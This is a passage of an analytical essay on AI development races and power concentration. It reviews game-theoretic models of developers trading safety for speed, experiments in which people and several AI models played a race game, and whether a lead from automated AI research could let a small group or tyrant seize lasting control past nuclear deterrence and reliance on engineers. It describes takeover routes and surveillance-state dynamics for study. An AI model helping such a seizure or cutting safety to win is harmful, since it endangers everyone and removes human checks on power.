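One can extend the model to cover this. With an enmity of 2 and a lead of 0.2, the formula would give the leader a safety of 0.1. But the leader doesn't have to go that low, because its rival can't reduce its own safety below 0, and a leader with a safety just under 0.2 stays ahead even then. So the leader's safety never falls below the lead, *D*, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent whether enmity is 1, 2 or 10. In reality more hatred could still do more damage, because a team that prefers disaster to defeat has a reason to sabotage the leader's safety work, which the model doesn't include.

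A further extension assumes that one team cares only about being first. It takes no precautions, because they would slow it down. If it is 0.2 behind a careful leader, the leader has to reduce its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, which means an 80 per cent risk of disaster. The leader will accept that risk even if neither team minds the other winning, because losing to a team with no precautions means certain disaster.

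The careful team could instead insist on complete safety and try to win on capability alone. Suppose each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2. The careful team then wins only if its capability is more than 1 point higher, which happens one time in eight. If capabilities range from 0 to 5, it wins about a third of the time. How much a race favours recklessness therefore depends on how much speed a team gains by cutting corners, compared with how much it gains from talent, chips and money.

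### More teams and more knowledge

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out the risk when teams know less about each other. These are the chances of disaster from their formulas when enmity is 1 and capabilities range from 0 to 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% |

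More teams make the race riskier in all three cases. A team with four rivals cuts more corners because it will probably lose and never face the consequences.

Adding teams lowers the risk in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters enough. Weak teams then take the most risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. With capabilities from 0 to 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent for two teams and 0.5 per cent for five.

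The table also suggests that knowledge is dangerous, but that result assumes the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race between two states in which luck also affects who wins. It calls a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a few corners can greatly improve a state's chance of winning.

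When two states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that one is far ahead. The leader can then be careful, and the other has little to gain from rushing. Or they may discover that they are close, and both cut back on safety to get ahead. In one of Emery-Xu and colleagues' simulations, with an enmity of 0.9, the first effect is stronger in moderately decisive races, so knowing each other's capabilities makes those races safer. The second effect is stronger only in very decisive races.

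Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds as early as 1959, so the United States hurried to build its own. In 1961 the United States learned that the Soviets had 4, while it had 40. Better information might have calmed that race. But when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, everyone could see its progress, and the United States rushed to launch its own within four months. The researchers chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are not much of a test of it.

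AI developers publish benchmark scores and can try each other's products, so they have a fair idea of how close they are to one another. Because the leading developers are close, this knowledge probably intensifies the race on balance. They know less about their rivals' unreleased models.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the eventual loser can cause a disaster too, for example by running dangerous tests. This makes the race more dangerous. Each state's precautions protect it less, so it takes fewer of them.

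### How recklessness spreads without hatred

Developers may just copy whoever is doing well rather than calculate like this. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, simulated a population of 100 developers who race in pairs and tend to imitate the more successful ones. Some are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start safe and then copy their opponent's last move. Unsafe developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

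In a short race where the final prize matters far more than anything earned along the way, suppose unsafe developers work *s* times as fast (*s* now stands for speed). They can earn up to *s* times as much in a given time, but they lose it all with probability *p*. Everyone is better off developing safely if *s*(1 − *p*) < 1, or equivalently if *p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But safe behaviour spreads by imitation only if it also does well against unsafe rivals. A safe developer gets half the prize on average against another safe one and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe developer gets the whole prize against a safe one and half against another unsafe one. Adding the two cases together, the unsafe developer gets three times as much, so safety spreads only if *p* is more than 1 − 1/(3*s*).

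If cutting corners makes developers 50 per cent faster, these thresholds are 33 and 78 per cent. When the risk of a setback is between them, developers would all be better off if they all acted safely, but nearly all of them end up cutting corners. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. Below 33 per cent, they think risk-taking is good for the population as a whole, though they measure this by the developers' average earnings. They report that the thresholds stay the same if developers share the damage from a setback.

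In very long races, income along the way matters more than the final prize, so safe developers do better, even at some levels of risk where unsafe ones would win a short race. If developers come to believe that the race will end soon, a previously careful group could therefore become reckless without anyone's character changing. The model doesn't assume that any developer is malicious or enjoys risk.

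### Does fear of disaster slow a race down?

Most people would expect the prospect of a terrible enough disaster to make racers stop. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, find that it can. In their model, which dates from May 2026, two states each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state's expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*r*(1 − *W*) − (1 − *r*)*C*]

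Here *s* is the state's own safety and *r* is its rival's. A safe win is worth 1, and *C* is the harm from an uncontrolled superintelligence on the same scale. *W* is the winner's advantage, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing). A state that pauses has a safety of 1. A state that races has a safety of 0.85, meaning a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers.

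If two equally capable states both pause, each wins half the time and expects 1 − *W*/2. If both race, each expects 0.85(1 − *W*/2) − 0.15*C*. To see whether either would break a joint pause, one also needs to know how much racing alone helps. In the version of the model where technological uncertainty is low, a state that races alone wins about 82 per cent of the time. With *C* = 1, the payoffs are:

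| | *W* = 1 | *W* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Race alone | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Pause alone | 0.06 | 0.27 |

In both columns, the two states would rather pause together than race together. When the winner takes everything, each does better still by racing while the other pauses, so both race. When the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value, a state that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too. This is Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

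States also have more reason to pause when a catastrophe would be worse (a higher *C*). With *W* = 1, a state that expects its rival to pause should do the same if *C* is above about 1.6. If it expects its rival to race, it should pause only if *C* is above about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues cap *W* at 1, but a state that thinks its rival is malevolent might put it higher. If *W* were 2, *C* would have to be above 4.2 for a state to match its rival's pause. Fear of a malevolent rival can therefore offset much of the restraint that fear of catastrophe would otherwise produce.

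Caution can also help the less careful side when the states are unequal. Suppose *W* is 1, *C* is 2, and one state is ahead by 0.2, enough to give it an 88 per cent chance of winning if both follow the same policy. The leader then does best to pause and the other state does best to race, which raises the other state's chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. The leader accepts this because racing would make a catastrophe too likely.

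Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about a race that is already under way. Tan first argued in December 2025 that if a disaster would hit both sides equally, it makes no difference to the decision about who should go first.

Suppose deploying an AI costs 10, the AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and a disaster would cost each side 1,000. A state that holds back while its rival deploys still faces the 20 per cent risk, so it compares only the prize with the cost of deployment. Going first is better than going second if the prize exceeds 12.5, since 80 per cent of 12.5 is 10. But the risk of disaster adds an expected loss of 200, so deployment is worth more than it costs only if the prize exceeds 262.5.

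Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where both sides rush to deploy although each expects to end up worse off than if nobody did. If the loss from the disaster would be 2,000, the lower limit stays at 12.5 and the upper one rises to 512.5, so a worse disaster makes the region larger without slowing anyone down.

Tan's result depends on the strong assumption that if one side waits, the other will immediately deploy something just as dangerous. If waiting would persuade the rival to wait too, or if the extra time would make either side's AI safer, the size of the disaster would matter again. The result is therefore most convincing for the last stage of a race between rivals who have stopped trusting each other. Roussel and colleagues' model fits an earlier stage, when governments can still choose whether to race.

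Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. Suppose a developer thinks its own AI has an 80 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 70 per cent. It believes that going first would reduce the expected loss from disaster by ten times the cost of deployment, so it should go first even if the prize is worth nothing. If its rival also believes its own AI is the safer one by the same margin, both will rush.

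Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about companies. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and each puts a larger share into speed as the number of firms grows. Above a certain number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative for them. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

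But their model is more favorable to careful developers than some of the others. A firm can make the race safer by going more slowly and investing more in safety, because its rivals slow down too, provided they believe it will do so.

### People and AI models in race games

These are all theories, and there is little direct evidence of how people behave in such races. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had about 340 people play an online game in pairs, each in the role of a company developing a technology. In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more points straight away.

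The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, or the two split them if they were level. But a winner might have a setback and lose everything. The risk rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the version of the game.

In an average nine-round game with the 90 per cent maximum, two players who always choose Safe get 59 points each, while two who always choose Unsafe can expect about 7 each. But a player who chooses Unsafe once against a rival who is always Safe wins the whole prize, with a 10 per cent risk of losing it, and can expect about 99. The game rewards being slightly more reckless than the other player, much as the second team in Armstrong and colleagues' model needs only to cut its safety far enough to overtake.

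Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, but they found no difference. They had also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would affect how they played, but it didn't. People did choose Unsafe more often in a version with a maximum risk of 10 per cent, which the researchers added after seeing the first results.

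They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that the odds of choosing Unsafe roughly doubled if the opponent had just chosen it. The evidence for the title's claim, that falling behind drives unsafe choices, is much weaker. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another, and it applied only when both players had just chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, those further ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose Unsafe again.

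A bigger problem is that the experiment had no comparison group developing the technology without a rival, so the results can't show that competition made anyone less careful. They do suggest that once one side cuts corners, the other tends to follow. Another limitation is that setbacks hurt only the player who caused them, whereas an AI disaster could hurt everybody.

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people had chosen Unsafe 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17 per cent of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 chose it 22 and 33 per cent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54 per cent. Google's three Gemini models were the most reckless, at 73 to 83 per cent. People also varied much more from one player to the next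 than most of the models did from one game to the next.

Winners chose Unsafe more often than losers did, by 16 percentage points among people and about 20 among the AI models. This isn't surprising in a game where Unsafe is faster. Some of those winners then lost everything to a setback.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, and told some of the models what sort of executive was running their company. When GPT-5-nano was in the lead, it chose Unsafe 6 per cent of the time if the executive had little appetite for risk and 63 per cent if the executive had a lot. With no description, it chose Unsafe 20 per cent of the time when leading and 33 per cent when last. For this model, the executive's appetite for risk mattered more than the model's position in the race. By contrast, Fernández Domingos and Han found that people's own attitude to risk made no clear difference.

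It is hard to know how seriously to take the AI results, because the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the game only 22 per cent of the time and expected payoffs only 17 per cent. The seven models in the main comparison may be much better at this, but several are small and cheap, and none was among the most capable available by the end of 2026.

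### Careless is not the same as cruel

Nearly all of these models give the competitors the same values, and none represents cruelty. The payoffs depend on who wins and whether there is a disaster. How the winner treats everyone else matters only by making rivals more afraid of losing. A tyrant who wants to live long and enjoy his power has as much to lose from a disaster as anyone, so in Armstrong and colleagues' model he would be as careful as a kind competitor and no more likely to win.

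People who can't bear to lose do have an advantage. Suppose neither of two teams knows its own capability or its rival's, and each capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The first team has an enmity of 0.5 and the second has 1. Solving Armstrong and colleagues' model for this case gives a safety level of 0.78 for the first team and 0.68 for the second. The second team wins 60 per cent of the time, although it is no more capable on average. The chance of disaster is 28 per cent, whereas it would be zero if both teams had an enmity of 0.5.

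Some malevolent people and fanatics would have high enmity towards their rivals. A narcissist may find defeat unbearable, and a fanatic may think a world run by unbelievers is no better than a ruined one. But a well-meaning developer who is convinced that a rival would enslave or kill everyone also has high enmity, and gets the same advantage. The models give no reason to think that malevolent people outnumber frightened, well-meaning ones among developers with high enmity.

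Careless competitors can also do damage without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, mainly because democracies tend to take more care to avoid casualties in war. In their model, a democracy takes fewer precautions when it races against an autocracy than against another democracy, so the race is more dangerous even if the democracy wins.

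Carelessness also makes it harder to end up in control of the AI. In the example with unequal enmity, the team that hates losing wins 60 per cent of the time, but a third of its victories end in disaster. It gets a working AI 41 per cent of the time, compared with 31 per cent for its calmer rival, so its advantage is smaller than it first appears. A team that took no precautions would win even more races, but in this model it would never get an AI that obeyed it. The competitor most likely to rule is therefore slightly less careful than the others, and could be a patient, calculating tyrant or someone who sincerely wants to save the world.

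## Can a small group turn a lead into lasting control?

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race ends when a team builds a working AI. A real winner would still have to use that AI to overpower everyone else, including countries with nuclear weapons, and then stay in power. Some sceptics think no developer will ever be far enough ahead to do this, and others think a ruler will always need many people who can refuse to help.

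### How three months could become thirty

Suppose two developers follow the same path three months apart, and the leader builds AI that does all its research ten times as fast as people did. In the three months before the other developer reaches that point, the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 30 months. Both then work at the new speed, so the leader stays three months ahead by the calendar, but its lead measured at the old rate of progress has grown from three months to 30 months.

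Two and a half years in AI is roughly the gap between GPT-4o, which was new in mid-2024, and Claude Fable 5.2 in December 2026. Hackers using the newer model would have an enormous advantage over hackers using the older one. But the lead is less useful for anything that has to be manufactured. If a new weapon takes both sides a year to produce, the leader has it only three months before its rival does.

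The gap could grow much larger if research kept accelerating, but automating research doesn't guarantee that it will. Suppose the first doubling of an AI's capability takes 12 months, and each doubling makes the AI twice as fast at research. If each doubling also takes 50 per cent more work than the last, because the easy ideas have gone, the next two take 9 months and just under 7. The total never exceeds 48 months, so in theory capability becomes infinite within four years. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though AI does all the research.

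*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this feedback loop into three stages. Better AI has to provide more research labour, the extra labour has to increase the total research effort, and the extra effort has to produce better AI. The second stage could fail because researchers also need compute for their experiments. A million brilliant AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting if they had to share the chips that a thousand people use now.

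### How far ahead anyone is

Companies don't publish full details of their best internal models, so most estimates of leads compare publicly available models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that combines many tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model in November, and it grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The research group Epoch AI used a different index and estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January 2026.

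Anyone with enough chips can therefore run an AI about three months behind the best public one, which makes it harder for a usurper to have powerful AI to himself. But the gap is wider for some of the skills he would most want. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

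Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found that these models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. One possible reason is that developers train their models on material that resembles the public tests.

Unreleased models add to the real lead. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), says that AI companies also run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as the public uses, so they can do more even with the same model. The figure is loose, but a company's leaders clearly have a bigger advantage over the public than the scores show.

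Espionage could quickly wipe out a lead of any size. The thief would still need chips to run the stolen model, and if AI progress were ten times faster than before, the model would fall ten months behind, at the old pace, after only one month. To keep up, the thief would have to keep stealing or steal an AI good enough to continue the research by itself. Stolen ideas can also be valuable. When outside researchers examined Anthropic's work in 2026, the company removed details from their report that it thought might speed up other developers. Espionage would keep power divided between states, but it wouldn't help the citizens of those states.

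### Is AI research already speeding up?

That outside study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is the best evidence so far on whether AI speeds up AI research. Over 11 weeks, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the tests.

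METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached its conclusions. Mowshowitz takes the conclusions seriously anyway, and says a naive extrapolation puts fully self-improving AI less than a year away.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a less dramatic explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun in 2024. The speed of OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Nobody credited AI assistants with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. The speed of Anthropic's progress doubled in late 2025, which may have been the same one-off improvement arriving later. In that case, Anthropic was catching up and the industry as a whole wasn't accelerating again. METR's estimate falls to 1.4 times when it includes other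 companies' models, which fits this explanation.

OpenAI's own figures are open to a similar doubt. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company published its pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) calculated from 13 models that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast.

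The pseudonymous gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks ordinary human research could explain most of this. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of improvements reached its models at about the same time. If so, the curve should flatten again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability because, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn, among other things, to write code and solve science problems.

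*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which Epoch AI asked AI models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the models had never seen. In the published method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The AI models ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computer time, but their best effort achieved only 15 per cent of the published method's gain. This was an early result based on a single method.

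The two findings are compatible, because an AI can write code and run experiments quickly without having many good ideas of its own. Davidson thinks METR's findings make full automation of AI research look much closer, but make an intelligence explosion afterwards only moderately more likely. A doubling of research speed without faster growth in training compute is evidence that extra labour can help without extra chips, but it doesn't show that labour could make research ten times as fast. At double speed, a three-month lead amounts to six months of ordinary progress, which isn't enough to take over the world.

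### Would nuclear weapons still deter a superintelligence?

The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that even 30 months might not be enough against a country with nuclear weapons. A nuclear power can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army, so a weak country can deter a strong one. North Korea has a tiny economy and 7 per cent of the population of the United States, but no advantage in warheads or soldiers would let the United States invade it safely.

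To overcome nuclear deterrence, the owner of a superintelligence would have to destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons in a surprise attack, or stop practically all of them from arriving. Fearon thinks neither is likely. The attack would have to deal with submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time. It would involve thousands of steps, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. If 1,000 independent steps each had a 99.9 per cent chance of working, the chance that all of them worked would be only 37 per cent. At 99.99 per cent each, it would be 90 per cent, and few leaders would accept a one-in-ten chance of losing their biggest cities.

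The defender can make the attacker's task even harder by adding decoys, cutting its command systems off from outside networks, or choosing its plans by tossing a coin in private. If AI made it possible to see through the oceans, submarines could hide in large lakes such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. If missile defences became perfect, a country could smuggle small bombs into enemy cities the way criminals smuggle drugs.

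One objection is that many of these measures take years, while an intelligence explosion might leave only months. It is most convincing for attacks that need only software, because sensors and missiles also take time to build and the defender already has a working deterrent. Fearon thinks that disabling an enemy's command systems would probably work only temporarily, and that the attacker would then have to attack physically or overthrow the government.

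Amodei's worry about propaganda is harder to answer. Fearon concedes that his defences would fail against an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the people in charge of the weapons, but he considers this fanciful and objects to arguments that give AI any power one can imagine. He also has a good answer to people who think that better actors must win the race. If AI could really do anything that physics allows, he says, racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could hold even their own government to account once it had such power.

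But leaders may not believe Fearon. Karl Mueller and Miles Brundage, who wrote other chapters in the same collection, share Rendall and colleagues' worry that a mistaken fear of a rival's AI could lead to an attack. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely but accepts that such fears could be dangerous in a crisis.

His argument also leaves many people unprotected. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and he accepts that AI could help an army take territory from countries without them, so a leader could rule most of the world without fighting a nuclear power.

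Nuclear weapons don't protect people from their own government. Somebody who seized power in Washington or Beijing would command his country's nuclear weapons, and they would protect him from the kind of invasion that ended the Khmer Rouge's rule, as they already protect Kim Jong Un. So if Fearon is right, nuclear weapons make it less likely that a single tyrant will rule everybody, but they also make a tyrant in a nuclear-armed country harder to remove.

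### Can a dictator automate his henchmen?

A ruler's own helpers might still remove him. Gunitsky (2026), in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!*, summarises an article he wrote with the security expert Bruce Schneier for *Foreign Affairs*. Dictators need police officers, censors and generals but can't trust them, and the most capable are the most dangerous. A general who wins wars is also well placed to start a coup. Dictators therefore often choose loyal mediocrities, and their states govern badly and can't handle a crisis.

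AI seems to let a ruler avoid this trade-off between loyalty and competence, because he can use it to watch his officials or replace them. A Chinese system called Zero Trust compared records from more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement or favouring relatives. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian state broadcaster RT, has said that some of its presenters aren't real people, and that they need no salary and won't get arrested. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years.

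Gunitsky and Schneier expect this to disappoint the dictators. The officials Zero Trust was watching pressured local governments, which began to scale it back in 2019. The systems that replace officials also need engineers to build, repair and retrain them. The ruler can't judge this work, so he comes to depend on a small group of engineers whom he understands even less than his old henchmen. Gunitsky and Schneier call them "digital praetorians", after the Roman emperors' bodyguards, who eventually sold the throne.

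These engineers could help a mutiny without using force. They could delay the alerts by a few hours, or make the cameras fail to recognise the rebels, so that the ruler wouldn't know until it was too late. The Russian government already treats such people carefully. After IT specialists began to leave the country in 2022, it excused them from military service and subsidised their mortgages.

Most dictators also can't build the best AI at home and will have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle, American companies subject to American law, will operate the UAE's huge new data centre. In June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June. A dictator whose police depended on those models would have lost access to them during the shutdown.

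The argument that rulers will keep depending on engineers is strong for most of today's autocrats, but weaker for the winner of an AI race. Gunitsky says that AI systems won't run themselves "at least for the foreseeable future", but mentions that a prominent AI researcher told him the opposite. An intelligence explosion requires AI that can do the work of AI engineers. If AI never reaches that point, rulers will still need engineers, but nobody is likely to gain a decisive lead through automated research. If it does, someone could gain such a lead, and the AI could probably maintain the surveillance system as well.

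The winner also wouldn't need to rent anything from abroad. Even if the engineers turned on him and took control, a few unaccountable people would still be in charge.

A smaller group of helpers is also easier to watch and to bribe. Suppose each helper has a 1 per cent chance of exposing a plot, independently of the others. With 1,000 helpers, somebody almost certainly exposes it, but with 50 there is a 61 per cent chance that nobody does. Each of the 50 could do more damage than an ordinary soldier, as Gunitsky and Schneier say, but the ruler could afford to make them all extremely rich.

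### When the machine accuses the wrong people

A ruler who replaces officials still has to work out which citizens to fear. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that any system that predicts who is dangerous will make mistakes, and that the ruler can only choose which kind. If the system flags people easily, the ruler punishes many innocent people and causes a backlash, but if it flags only the clearest cases, it misses real opponents.

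Opponents willing to act are rare, which makes them harder to identify accurately. In a country of 100 million adults, 10,000 of whom are plotting against the government, a system that catches 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else would flag 9,900 plotters and about a million innocent people. If the system required stronger evidence before flagging anyone, so that it wrongly flagged only one innocent person in 10,000 but caught only half the plotters, it would flag about 10,000 innocent people and miss 5,000 plotters.

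Anastasopoulos and Lian don't expect better technology to remove this problem, because officials manipulate the figures and citizens adapt by wearing masks, writing in code or moving to private chats. Local officials in China have reasons to be too strict, since their superiors judge them on how quiet their districts are. When this causes anger, Beijing blames the excesses on others and loosens the rules until the next sensitive moment.

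Their main example is the end of China's "zero covid" policy. Local officials enforced harsh lockdowns for almost three years. In November 2022 protesters across the country held up blank sheets of paper, so the police had no forbidden words to punish. On 7 December the government announced its most sweeping relaxation of the rules.

The example shows that a government with extensive surveillance can still misjudge its people and have to back down. But officials following orders caused much of the trouble, and the Communist Party stayed in power. Such mistakes make a dictatorship clumsy and unpopular, but they don't necessarily shorten its rule.

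The argument also assumes that a ruler has to care about backlash. Stalin's police arrested huge numbers of innocent people, yet he kept power until he died. A ruler whose soldiers and workers were machines would have even less to fear from angry citizens, and a sadist might not see the false accusations as a drawback.

### Why rulers have shared power

Rulers often share power because they need something from the people they govern. Medieval English kings summoned parliaments largely to obtain taxes. In 1918, after a war that had needed millions of soldiers and munitions workers, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. Historians disagree about how much the war contributed, but governments find it hard to ignore people who can stop the factories or refuse to fight.

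AI could free a ruler from the threat of strikes and mutinies by replacing his workers and soldiers with machines. Nobody could then force him to share his wealth, though he could still choose to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument about the slow loss of human influence therefore applies to a deliberate tyrant as well.

Turning a lead into lasting control would take time, and this would leave a small group vulnerable. In 2026 the AI industry depends on people in many countries who make chips, run power stations and repair cooling systems. A ruler who lost their cooperation could keep his existing data centres going for a while but would struggle to replace the hardware. To do without these people, he would need robots that could run the whole chain of production, which would require progress in factories as well as in software. Until then, ordinary workers would keep some of their old power,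 though he could force many of them to work, as past dictators did.

Some critics think all of this distracts from abuses that are already happening. In 2023 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues made this objection to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They wanted attention on present harms, including the concentration of power in a few companies. Gunitsky likewise says that parts of the automated autocratic state are already running in Beijing, Moscow and Abu Dhabi. Fearon similarly complains that fear of wonder weapons draws attention away from terrorists who might use AI to make biological weapons.

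The critics are right that people can oppose a government's use of AI to find dissidents without believing in superintelligence, and a debate about 2030 does little to help a dissident in prison. But concerns about present abuses and future seizures of power overlap more than the criticism suggests. Rules on who may see everyone's messages, or on whom a police system obeys, would help against both. The concerns conflict when people claim that a democracy must accept fewer limits on its own AI to beat China, because they are using a future danger to excuse a present one.

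### What to watch for

Several things that could happen in the next few years would make one side more convincing:

| Question | Evidence that lasting control is possible | Evidence for the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI research keep accelerating? | A company that has already doubled its speed doubles it again, without faster growth in compute | Progress settles at the new speed, and OpenAI's loss curve flattens |
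| Can AI invent methods? | Models match new human methods they have never seen | They keep falling far short |
| Do leads grow? | The gap between the best internal models and open-weight ones widens to a year or more | Rivals and open-weight models stay a few months behind |
| Do nuclear deterrents survive? | AI lets navies track submarines reliably in exercises | Decoys and new hiding places keep working against the best AI |
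| Can rulers do without people? | A government's AI keeps running after its engineers resign or go on strike | Engineers or foreign suppliers can still shut it down |

The UAE's plan could provide some early evidence on the last question. If AI agents do run half of its federal operations by 2028, the number of officials who lose their jobs will matter less than how many people can still switch the agents off and whether any of those people live in the UAE.

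## How likely a malevolent winner is, and by which route

Several routes make up the 23 per cent chance that nonplus gives to fewer than 25 people controlling the future. The two most likely are that an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, and that a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. More than half of the total involves a head of government. Routes led by a company leader add up to only about 8 per cent, mostly because nonplus expects a government to notice when one of its companies is growing too powerful and to be able to step in. That figure should be higher if Cotra is right that a government could come to depend on a company's AI for its defence.

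To get these numbers, nonplus made gut estimates about small questions, fed them into a simple model, and combined the results with gut estimates about the larger ones. To use invented figures, if an autocracy had a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the democracies, and such a victory would leave a handful of people in control 40 per cent of the time, the chance of a handful gaining control by this route would be 8 per cent. Breaking the question up helps people see where they disagree, but if the 20 per cent should have been 40, the answer doubles. nonplus's estimates have wide ranges.

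Other people's estimates are hard to compare because they cover slightly different outcomes. The forum post *concentration risk is probably more important than alignment* gives a better than even chance that the world is heading for stable autocracy by default, which could include autocracies run by hundreds of officials, or many separate autocracies. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus puts the chance that several powers will share transformative AI at 74 per cent. Those powers could be ruled by a few dictators, so this estimate is not necessarily more reassuring than the forum post's.

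### How common are dark traits?

A group of fewer than 25 people could be a family, a company board or China's Politburo, and nonplus's figure includes such groups whatever their character. To estimate how likely such a group is to be malevolent, we could start with how common dark traits are in the population.

Psychopathy has had more attention than most of these traits, but Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues (2021), in *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population*, found only 15 studies of how common it is, covering 11,497 adults. The combined estimate was 4.5 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 7.9 per cent, and the rate was higher among men. The studies that used the standard 20-item checklist gave a combined estimate of 1.2 per cent. *What is malevolence?*, a review of research on dark traits, favours the higher figure because the checklist gives a lot of weight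 to criminal behaviour, and the people most likely to affect the long-term future are those who never get convicted.

The figures for narcissistic personality disorder vary even more, because researchers count symptoms differently. In one survey of 43,093 American adults, about 6.2 per cent had at least five of the nine symptoms and said that at least one of them caused problems in their life. When other researchers counted only symptoms that caused distress or problems, the rate in the same survey fell to 1 per cent. The stricter definition makes sense for a doctor deciding whom to treat, but it leaves out narcissists who are happy with themselves, and they may be more likely to reach positions of power.

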